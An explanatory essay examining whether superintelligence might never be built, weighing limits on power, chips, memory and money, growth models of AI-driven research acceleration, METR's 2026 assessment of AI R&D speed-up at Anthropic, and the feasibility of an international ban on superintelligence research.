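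The world as a whole is much further from running out of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, similar to the peak demand of New York State. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so these data centres would use only about 1% of it even at full capacity. In 2025 Epoch AI expected AI's energy use to grow about 60% a year. At that rate AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates today by about 2036, so this growth can't last long either.

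AI chips get about 40% more efficient each year, so compute can grow faster than power. If power grew 1.6-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. If power took four years to double, as in the International Energy Agency's forecast, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

A single training run needs much of its power in one place, or in places with fast connections between them. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Epoch AI lists the largest known AI data centre today at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. But developers could spread a run over several sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

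Local opposition could make new sites harder to find. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. If one town refuses, a company can usually build somewhere else, so opposition is more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it, unless it leads to national laws.

### Chips and memory

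Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more. An accident or a war that closed its factories could disrupt the supply of chips for years.

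The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. Compute for the largest runs was growing 4 to 5 times a year, while total capacity was growing 2.3 times a year. If both trends continued, one run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so growth in training compute would have to slow to the growth rate of total capacity before then.

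Memory is now scarcer than processors. Alderson notes in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects shortages to get worse through 2027 and then ease as new factories open in 2028. Intel's chief executive said in February 2026 that he saw no relief before 2028.

The speed at which chips can read their memory also matters, because a model repeatedly reads its weights as it writes an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the total memory speed of AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year and their total processing power 3.4-fold. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, although Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. If demand keeps outgrowing supply, the most capable models will become more expensive and many users will switch to smaller ones. Such a shortage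 would be very different from a stall, because supply would still be more than tripling every year.

### Building time and training time

Bigger data centres generally take longer to build. The AI company xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for a very large site. Its forecast for Meta's Hyperion was four or five years, with an opening in late 2029 or 2030.

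So far the delay has been smaller than that. In a more recent list, Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, at the start of 2028. That would be nearly five times the record of May 2026, so the record would double about every eight months, compared with every seven months since August 2024. But construction schedules often slip, and Hyperion's may too.

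Adding more chips doesn't always make training faster. A model learns in steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to adjust the model's weights, and it can't begin until the previous step has finished. Suppose a run needs ten million steps, and at each step signals take at least five seconds to pass through all the layers and chips. The run will last at least 578 days, however many chips it uses. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point, because extra examples in a very large batch add little new information.

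According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI paper, training runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient on current hardware because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and there is a "latency wall" at around 2 × 10³¹. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the compute in leading training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that growth continued from Grok 4, runs would reach the first limit in late 2027 and the second in early 2032. Better connections between chips would delay both dates. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, considered power, chips, data and latency together and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030.

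Very long runs can also be a waste, because the developer could have waited for better chips and methods. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date, the developer can't upgrade anything after it starts, and a year's wait multiplies the available effective compute by *g*. A run of *d* years then provides effective compute in proportion to

*d* × *g*^(−*d*),

which is highest when *d* = 1 / ln *g*. At today's 11-fold growth, the best length is about five months. With level spending and 4.5-fold growth it is eight months, and if only chips improved, it would be two and a half years. So if other growth slowed down, developers could recover some of the loss by training for longer.

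### Revenue, debt and a crash

Money could run short before any of the physical inputs do. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and is projected to reach $800 billion or more in 2026. For the first time, that would exceed the cash their businesses bring in. The companies therefore rely increasingly on leases, joint ventures and private loans. These arrangements give them access to more money but can also hide how much they owe.

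AI developers' own spending is rising just as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Leading developers' revenue was growing threefold a year when Epoch AI examined it in 2025. Developers can pay for much of this themselves if revenue keeps up with spending, but otherwise they will depend on investors who are willing to wait for returns.

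AI data centres would need very large revenues to cover their costs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion, two thirds for computing equipment and one third for buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20, this comes to about $6 billion a year. The 183 gigawatts he expects the United States to complete by 2032 would then cost about $1.1 trillion a year, excluding electricity, staff and interest.

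AI could be worth that much if it made the whole economy more productive, but the statistics show little sign of this yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that the effect on productivity has been small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, and models have improved a lot since then. Use is growing rapidly, which is better news for investors, although falling prices mean that revenue grows more slowly than use.

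A crash would probably do the wider economy less harm than the size of the boom suggests. Furman analysed the boom with a model that the Federal Reserve uses. Investment in data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. The buildout had therefore raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom.

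If both booms ended, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman warns that this is just one model. The loans that Van Nieuwerburgh describes could make a crash worse if lenders had lost more than they realised.

A crash would be more serious for AI research. Developers that depend on outside money might fail or shrink, and nobody would build larger clusters for some years. But the data centres would remain, and new owners could buy them cheaply. Their chips would go out of date within years, but the buildings and power lines would last for decades.

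Waiting would also make a restart cheaper. The equipment in a one-gigawatt site now costs about $27 billion. If the amount of compute a dollar buys kept growing 1.5-fold each year, equipment with the same computing power would cost about $3.6 billion after five years. A crash might slow that improvement, because AI companies now pay for much of the work on new chips. But Genewein and colleagues note that the trend has lasted for six decades, and for most of that time chipmakers had other customers.

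### From a shortage to a permanent stop

These shortages limit how fast compute can grow more than how much people can eventually have, so the most likely result is slower growth. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that the slowdown will begin when each leading company has about 10 gigawatts of power, half of it for training. After that, compute for pretraining would grow little faster than chips improve.

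Carlsmith's figures from 2020 suggest that conventional digital chips could become at most 1,000 times more energy-efficient, and might hardly improve at all. If efficiency grew 40% a year, even a thousandfold gain would take about 20 years. After that, compute could grow only if people supplied more power or adopted a different kind of hardware, such as reversible computers.

A shortage of compute would become permanent if chips reached their limit, methods stopped improving, and people were unable or unwilling to devote more electricity and money to AI, all before anyone built superintelligence. They might be unwilling if cheap models did everything customers would pay for. But these conditions would have to last, and a single better method or a government that wanted superintelligence for its own reasons could end the shortage.

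The human brain gives us a reason to doubt that a lack of compute will prevent superintelligence. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years. Grok 4's training used roughly 800 times as many, or about eight times as many if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range. The comparison is not entirely fair, because evolution gave the brain a head start that a new network lacks. Still, it suggests that if there isn't enough compute to reach human-level AI, the problem is the methods. No one knows how much more compute a superintelligence would need.

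Slower growth still makes it more likely that superintelligence never arrives, because it leaves more time for something else to end the work. Suppose superintelligence requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. Developers would reach that level in about three years if effective compute grew 11-fold a year, 17 years if only chips improved, and 142 years if effective compute grew just 5% a year. With the 0.2% yearly chance of a permanent stop from the earlier example, the risk that the stop comes first would be under 1% in the first case, about 3% in the second and about 25% in the third.

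## Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Once spending on chips grows more slowly, AI progress will depend more on better methods, and good methods may get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law, a roughly constant yearly percentage gain in chip density, took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

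Chips still improved enormously during this period. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for four decades, which is 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with almost five doublings in the number of transistors on a chip.

AI systems could expand the research workforce much faster than universities can. Progress would then depend on whether research gets harder faster than AI systems get better at it.

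### Good's explosion and Thorstad's doubts

Each improvement to AI could be smaller than the last or take longer to find. I. J. Good expected AI to speed up research by more than enough to make up for this, and wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Princeton CITP gives an example in which a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence rose from 10 to 10 million, the machine would be a million times as intelligent but would improve only seven times as fast. Its intelligence would grow with time *T* roughly as *T* × log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth.

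The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against Good in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't offered strong enough evidence for it. He expects good ideas to get harder to find, as they did in chipmaking. He also expects bottlenecks, since one part of the work that doesn't speed up can hold back the rest. He points to physical limits on chips and notes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do.

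These are good reasons to doubt that machines would *quickly* become far more intelligent than people, which is the claim Thorstad attacks, but much weaker reasons to think that superintelligence will never arrive. Even Princeton CITP's slowly improving machine would eventually pass every level of intelligence if nothing else stopped it.

### A loop that fizzles can still grow forever

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Toby Ord discusses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

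d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

*A* is a measure of AI ability, such as algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the initial speed. The exponent *r* determines how much the current level of *A* helps with the next improvement. Doubling *A* multiplies d*A*/d*t* by 2^*r*.

If *r* is exactly 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate, so *A* grows by the same percentage every year. If *r* is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. If *r* is below 1, the percentage falls as *A* rises. Economists describe this last case as fizzling out, but it doesn't mean that growth ends. When *r* = 1/2, the equation is easy to solve:

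1. The rate of improvement is d*A*/d*t* = *k* × √*A*.
2. Dividing by √*A* and adding up over time gives 2√*A* − 2√*A*₀ = *kt*, where *A*₀ is the starting level.
3. So *A* = (√*A*₀ + *kt*/2)².

If *A*₀ and *k* are both 1, *A* is 4 after two years, 100 after 18 years and 10,000 after 198. Its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 10% when *A* is 100 and 1% when *A* is 10,000, but *A* still eventually passes any given level.

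The table shows how long *A* takes to grow when it starts with the same growth rate of 100% a year, close to the recent rate for AI methods:

| *r* | Tenfold | 1,000-fold | Million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 years | 500,000 years | 500 billion years |
| 0 | 9 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| 1/2 | 4.3 years | 61 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 3/2 | 1.4 years | 1.94 years | 1.998 years |

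In the first row, *A* grows without limit even though better technology slows further improvement. In the last row, *A* becomes infinite after exactly two years.

Ord gives a general formula for the time needed to reach any level, which adds up the time for each small step. If the rate of improvement stays above zero at every level up to the target, the total is finite. In a model like this, growth can level off only if the rate falls to zero at some level, as it does at 20 in the halving series from an earlier section. For superintelligence never to arrive, there would have to be such a ceiling, and diminishing returns alone don't create one.

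Growth without limit can still be very slow. On Epoch AI's index, each tenfold increase in effective compute has brought a roughly similar gain. When *r* = 1/2, each tenfold increase in *A* eventually takes about 3.2 times as long as the one before, so each similar gain on the index would take longer than the last. If ability itself has a ceiling, more efficient methods would only make it possible to reach that ceiling with less compute.

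### Two kinds of diminishing returns

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had separated two reasons why research slows down. In his model from 1995,

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive they are. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 1/2, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent *β* accounts for the easiest ideas running out, which economists call fishing out.

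With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, so *A* grows by a shrinking percentage. To keep the percentage steady, the workforce has to keep growing, and *A* then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as the workforce. For Moore's law this ratio was almost 5.

AI changes the model because better methods also add researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord shows what follows when AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the exponents combine to give

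*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

This is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. The loop needs no new hardware, although hardware limits are a common objection to an intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the hypothesis that AI systems able to handle the whole development cycle would set off such an explosion.

The history of chips is therefore hard to use as evidence against an explosion. Ideas did get harder to find, but a ratio of almost 5 is far above the 1 that runaway growth requires. Progress would have sped up dramatically if denser chips could have done all the work of designing and making the next generation. They couldn't, because chipmaking also needs factories, materials and experiments.

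Growth models reach different conclusions about AI mainly because they use different values for these exponents. A reply to the LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen* says that the best of about half a dozen models do predict an explosion. Ord points out that an efficiency model like this one describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the number of researchers keeps growing but they don't get any cleverer.

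### One point on the index, 15% more research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. They ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which means that it would speed up by itself even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

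return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Each year, methods became about three times as efficient, and staff and computing power for experiments roughly tripled, so the return is about 1 (ln 3 / ln 3). Research on AI methods has needed a much larger increase in effort than research on chips did for the same proportional gain.

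For the last quantity they use Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute increases by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so each point takes about 15% (1/6.5) more effective compute. The loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that extra research would then improve methods by 15%, which adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

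The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and labour is only one part of research. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point has probably been rising.

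The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate suggests, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return would halve and the threshold would double to about 31%.

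A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose it has 9/15, or 60%, of the strength it would need to sustain itself. An outside improvement of 1%, perhaps from new chips, then leads to a further 0.6% through better research, then 0.36%, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%.

In the long run, such a loop would make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without feedback, provided people kept adding chips and researchers. Once they stopped, growth would start to slow. AI could therefore more than double a company's rate of progress while the company was still far from an explosion.

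### The time each cycle takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to build and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and it changes what the strongest feedback can produce.

Suppose each new system's ability exceeds the previous system's by the square of the previous system's ability. Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount, but if each step took three months, ability would still grow 3.3-million-fold in 15 months.

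For growth to reach infinity by a fixed date, the cycles of improvement have to get shorter and shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI doing the research that doubles the speed of computers, so that each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date requires cycle times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up without limit.

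Making chips and training models both take time, so no real process could continue like this. If no cycle in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, growth would settle at four doublings a year, which is a 16-fold annual increase. This limit rules out infinite intelligence, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, which requires only a finite increase.

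Cycles could also get longer, for example if each generation needed a bigger data centre. If every generation doubled *A* but took twice as long as the last, *A* would grow roughly linearly. That would be a severe slowdown, but *A* would still eventually pass every level.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies keep most of these quantities secret, but the nonprofit METR got an unusually close look at them in 2026. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

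For the assessment described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

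METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
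| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli's estimate is lower because it counts the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more of that computing power for them, and Tadepalli attributes much of the gain to those purchases.

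Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

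The bottlenecks matter most for whether progress could stop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The finding also covers only a year, which is a very short time for judging whether progress could ever end.

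Anthropic's private documents are at least consistent with METR's estimate. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

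*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If each contributed half and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
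2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure would have to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold effect. It is encouraging that this roughly agrees with the calculation, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the speed-up.

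By Cotra's account, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. This weakens the naive projection she describes, in which compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress kept speeding up without faster growth in staff or computing power, that would be evidence that AI had crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A pace that doubled and then stayed constant would be consistent with AI still being below it.

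### How weak the loop could be

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that impressive benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing returns. He also argues that developers need exponentially more resources, and may need better AI, just to keep up the current pace.

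Another calculation in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how the loop could be that weak. It estimates the effect of AI ability on research by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much a point on the index is worth compared with running more AI researchers, which old data suggest is 0.15 to 0.3. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. If that share were 10%, the product would be 0.015 to 0.03, a tenth to a fifth of the 0.15 threshold. If it were 50%, the product would be 0.075 to 0.15, near or at the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising fast.

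METR's figures allow a rough test of Naam's estimate. The formula for a loop below the threshold implies that a loop with a fifth of the required strength would eventually make progress 1.25 times as fast, and one with a tenth would make it 1.11 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is more than Naam's loop would produce. If AI caused only half of the 1.4-fold acceleration found across all developers, the figure is 1.2, which would fit. The comparison is inconclusive because the formula describes the long run and METR measured a single year. Naam also wrote in September, before METR published its results and before OpenAI released its figures on falling pretraining loss.

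His claim is only about an explosion, and he expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, writes in his introduction that AI will probably soon be far better than people in most or all respects, whether or not there is an explosion.

### The parts of research that don't speed up

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert objects that automated research loses efficiency as it grows. He accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential because of friction that better models won't remove.

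Part of the friction is that AI can automate only some kinds of research. An agent can lower a single test loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert recalls that AutoML, software for automatically designing neural networks, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

More agents also bring diminishing returns. Lambert imagines a researcher who gives tasks to three or four agents a day, then to 30 or 40, then to 300 or 400. Few people could think of that many useful tasks, and similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction *p* of some work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

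1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. When AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the total speed-up is 5.3. When it speeds up the same 90% a thousandfold, the total is 9.9, and it can never exceed 10. Companies also have to decide which experiments get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and Lambert expects people to go on making those decisions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that when machines take over tasks, people's jobs shift towards the tasks that remain. They expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. If the same holds for AI research, automating most of a researcher's current tasks wouldn't automate the job, because the job would change.

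Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect in model training. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 1,000 times as efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole. They call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the unimproved process uses most of the compute. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's computing capacity, no improvement to the code can more than double its speed.

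AI could learn to do the remaining tasks. Amdahl's law sets a limit only for a fixed *p*, so if AI went from doing 90% of the work to doing 99%, the maximum speedup would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold. Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to make the judgements that Lambert thinks people will keep. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices about AI research with those of human researchers, its models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and a single research decision is much easier to assess than a research programme.

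Even if Lambert is right that progress will be linear, it would eventually reach any fixed target. A more serious possibility is that AI accelerates only in narrow abilities, because superintelligence is defined as surpassing experts in nearly every field. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms and at other tasks that a computer can check, while broad abilities lag behind because they depend on scarce data. Such a system might be a superb AI researcher and still not meet the definition. They add that a narrow system might discover methods that learn from much less data, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

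### What it would take for harder research to mean never

Difficult research could end progress altogether only if useful improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI ability depends on training compute *T* and on the quality of methods *A* as follows:

ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*.

If *T* stays fixed at 100, better methods stop helping once *A* reaches 100 and ability reaches 10,000. The scale-dependent improvements described in the previous section are some evidence for a milder version of this limit, but researchers may have found them because they were looking for methods that benefit from scale while their budgets grew. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work without more of it. Progress would stop permanently only if they never found any and compute never grew again.

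Otherwise the danger is that research takes so long that something else ends it. Suppose growth in chips and human researchers stopped permanently today, and superintelligence needed methods 1,000 times as efficient as today's. Suppose also that the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, with the strongest fishing-out effect that fits this figure (*λ* = *β* = 1). The exponent *r* then equals the loop's strength divided by the strength it needs to sustain itself. The last column uses the 0.2% yearly chance of a permanent stop from earlier examples.

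| Strength of the loop (*r*) | Time to reach 1,000-fold | Chance that the stop comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 1,000 years | 86% |
| 0.1 (Naam's lower figure) | 560 years | 67% |
| 0.2 (Naam's higher figure) | 310 years | 47% |
| 0.6 (from the 9% estimate) | 37 years | 7% |
| 1 (at the threshold) | 7 years | 1% |

If the 9% estimate is about right, AI could reach the target within a few decades even with no increase in chips or researchers. If Naam is right, it would take centuries, and "never" would be about as likely as not. But people would also have to avoid adding chips or researchers for all those centuries, because any lasting growth in either would shorten the wait.

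## Bans, war and collapse

Chips and research staff would not stay at the same level for centuries by chance, but governments could hold them there deliberately, and a large enough disaster could have the same effect.

### What a permanent ban would have to cover

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a detailed treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a 500th of what was used to train Grok 4, and monitor runs above 10²². It would also locate existing AI chips, forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and outlaw research that makes general AI more capable.

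The draft has to be this broad because any gap would let progress continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ban on chips alone would still let researchers get more out of existing chips. Researchers could also get around a ban that covered only today's neural networks by using other methods, some of which might need far less computing power.

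A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence forever would have to meet a higher standard than earlier arms treaties, because it would fail if even one violator succeeded in building it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since the nuclear treaty took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons. Many people still call it a success, because without it there might be dozens of nuclear powers.

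Every later generation would also have to keep the ban. If each 25-year generation had a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasted 1,000 years would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% per generation, it would be 67%. A ban could get stronger with age, as the taboo on slavery has, or a world authority could use AI short of superintelligence to watch for violations indefinitely. Such monitoring is probably the most plausible way for a ban to last, and also the most alarming, because it could keep a tyranny in power.

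The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would last only until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Even if it succeeded completely, it would therefore delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

### A shrinking target for inspectors

Better methods make a limit on computing power weaker every year. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations is enough to produce a dangerous system. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, then after ten years the same result will take only

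10²⁶ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations.

That is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 chips that anyone may keep without inspection would take about 500 years to complete the original run and three days to complete the later one. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of efficiency growth, of sixfold a year. At that rate, a single H100 could complete the later run in just over an hour.

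Governments could keep lowering the limits, but Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt. The human brain is a rough guide to how low the limits might have to go. On Carlsmith's central estimate, it does less computation in its first 20 years than the treaty already allows.

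The calculation probably overstates the problem, at least for the first decade. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that work best in very large training runs, so a small secret run would benefit less from them. Developers also made those gains with thousands of researchers and rapidly growing budgets, which a ban would take away.

### Whether a ban on research would solve this

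If a ban stopped all research, efficiency would stop rising and the limits would never need to change, but no ban would be that complete. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls this figure speculative.

The table shows what such a cut would achieve if progress is proportional to effort. It gives the time until a system that now takes 10²⁶ operations could be trained within each of the treaty's two limits:

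| Research effort compared with today | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 84 years |
| 1% | 420 years | 840 years |

A research ban could therefore delay superintelligence by centuries, but only if nearly everyone obeyed it. The figures may overstate the delay, because researchers get in each other's way and fewer of them would each achieve more. If the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of their number, as in an earlier example, cutting effort to 1% slows progress only to 10% of its former speed, and the times in the last row fall to 42 and 84 years.

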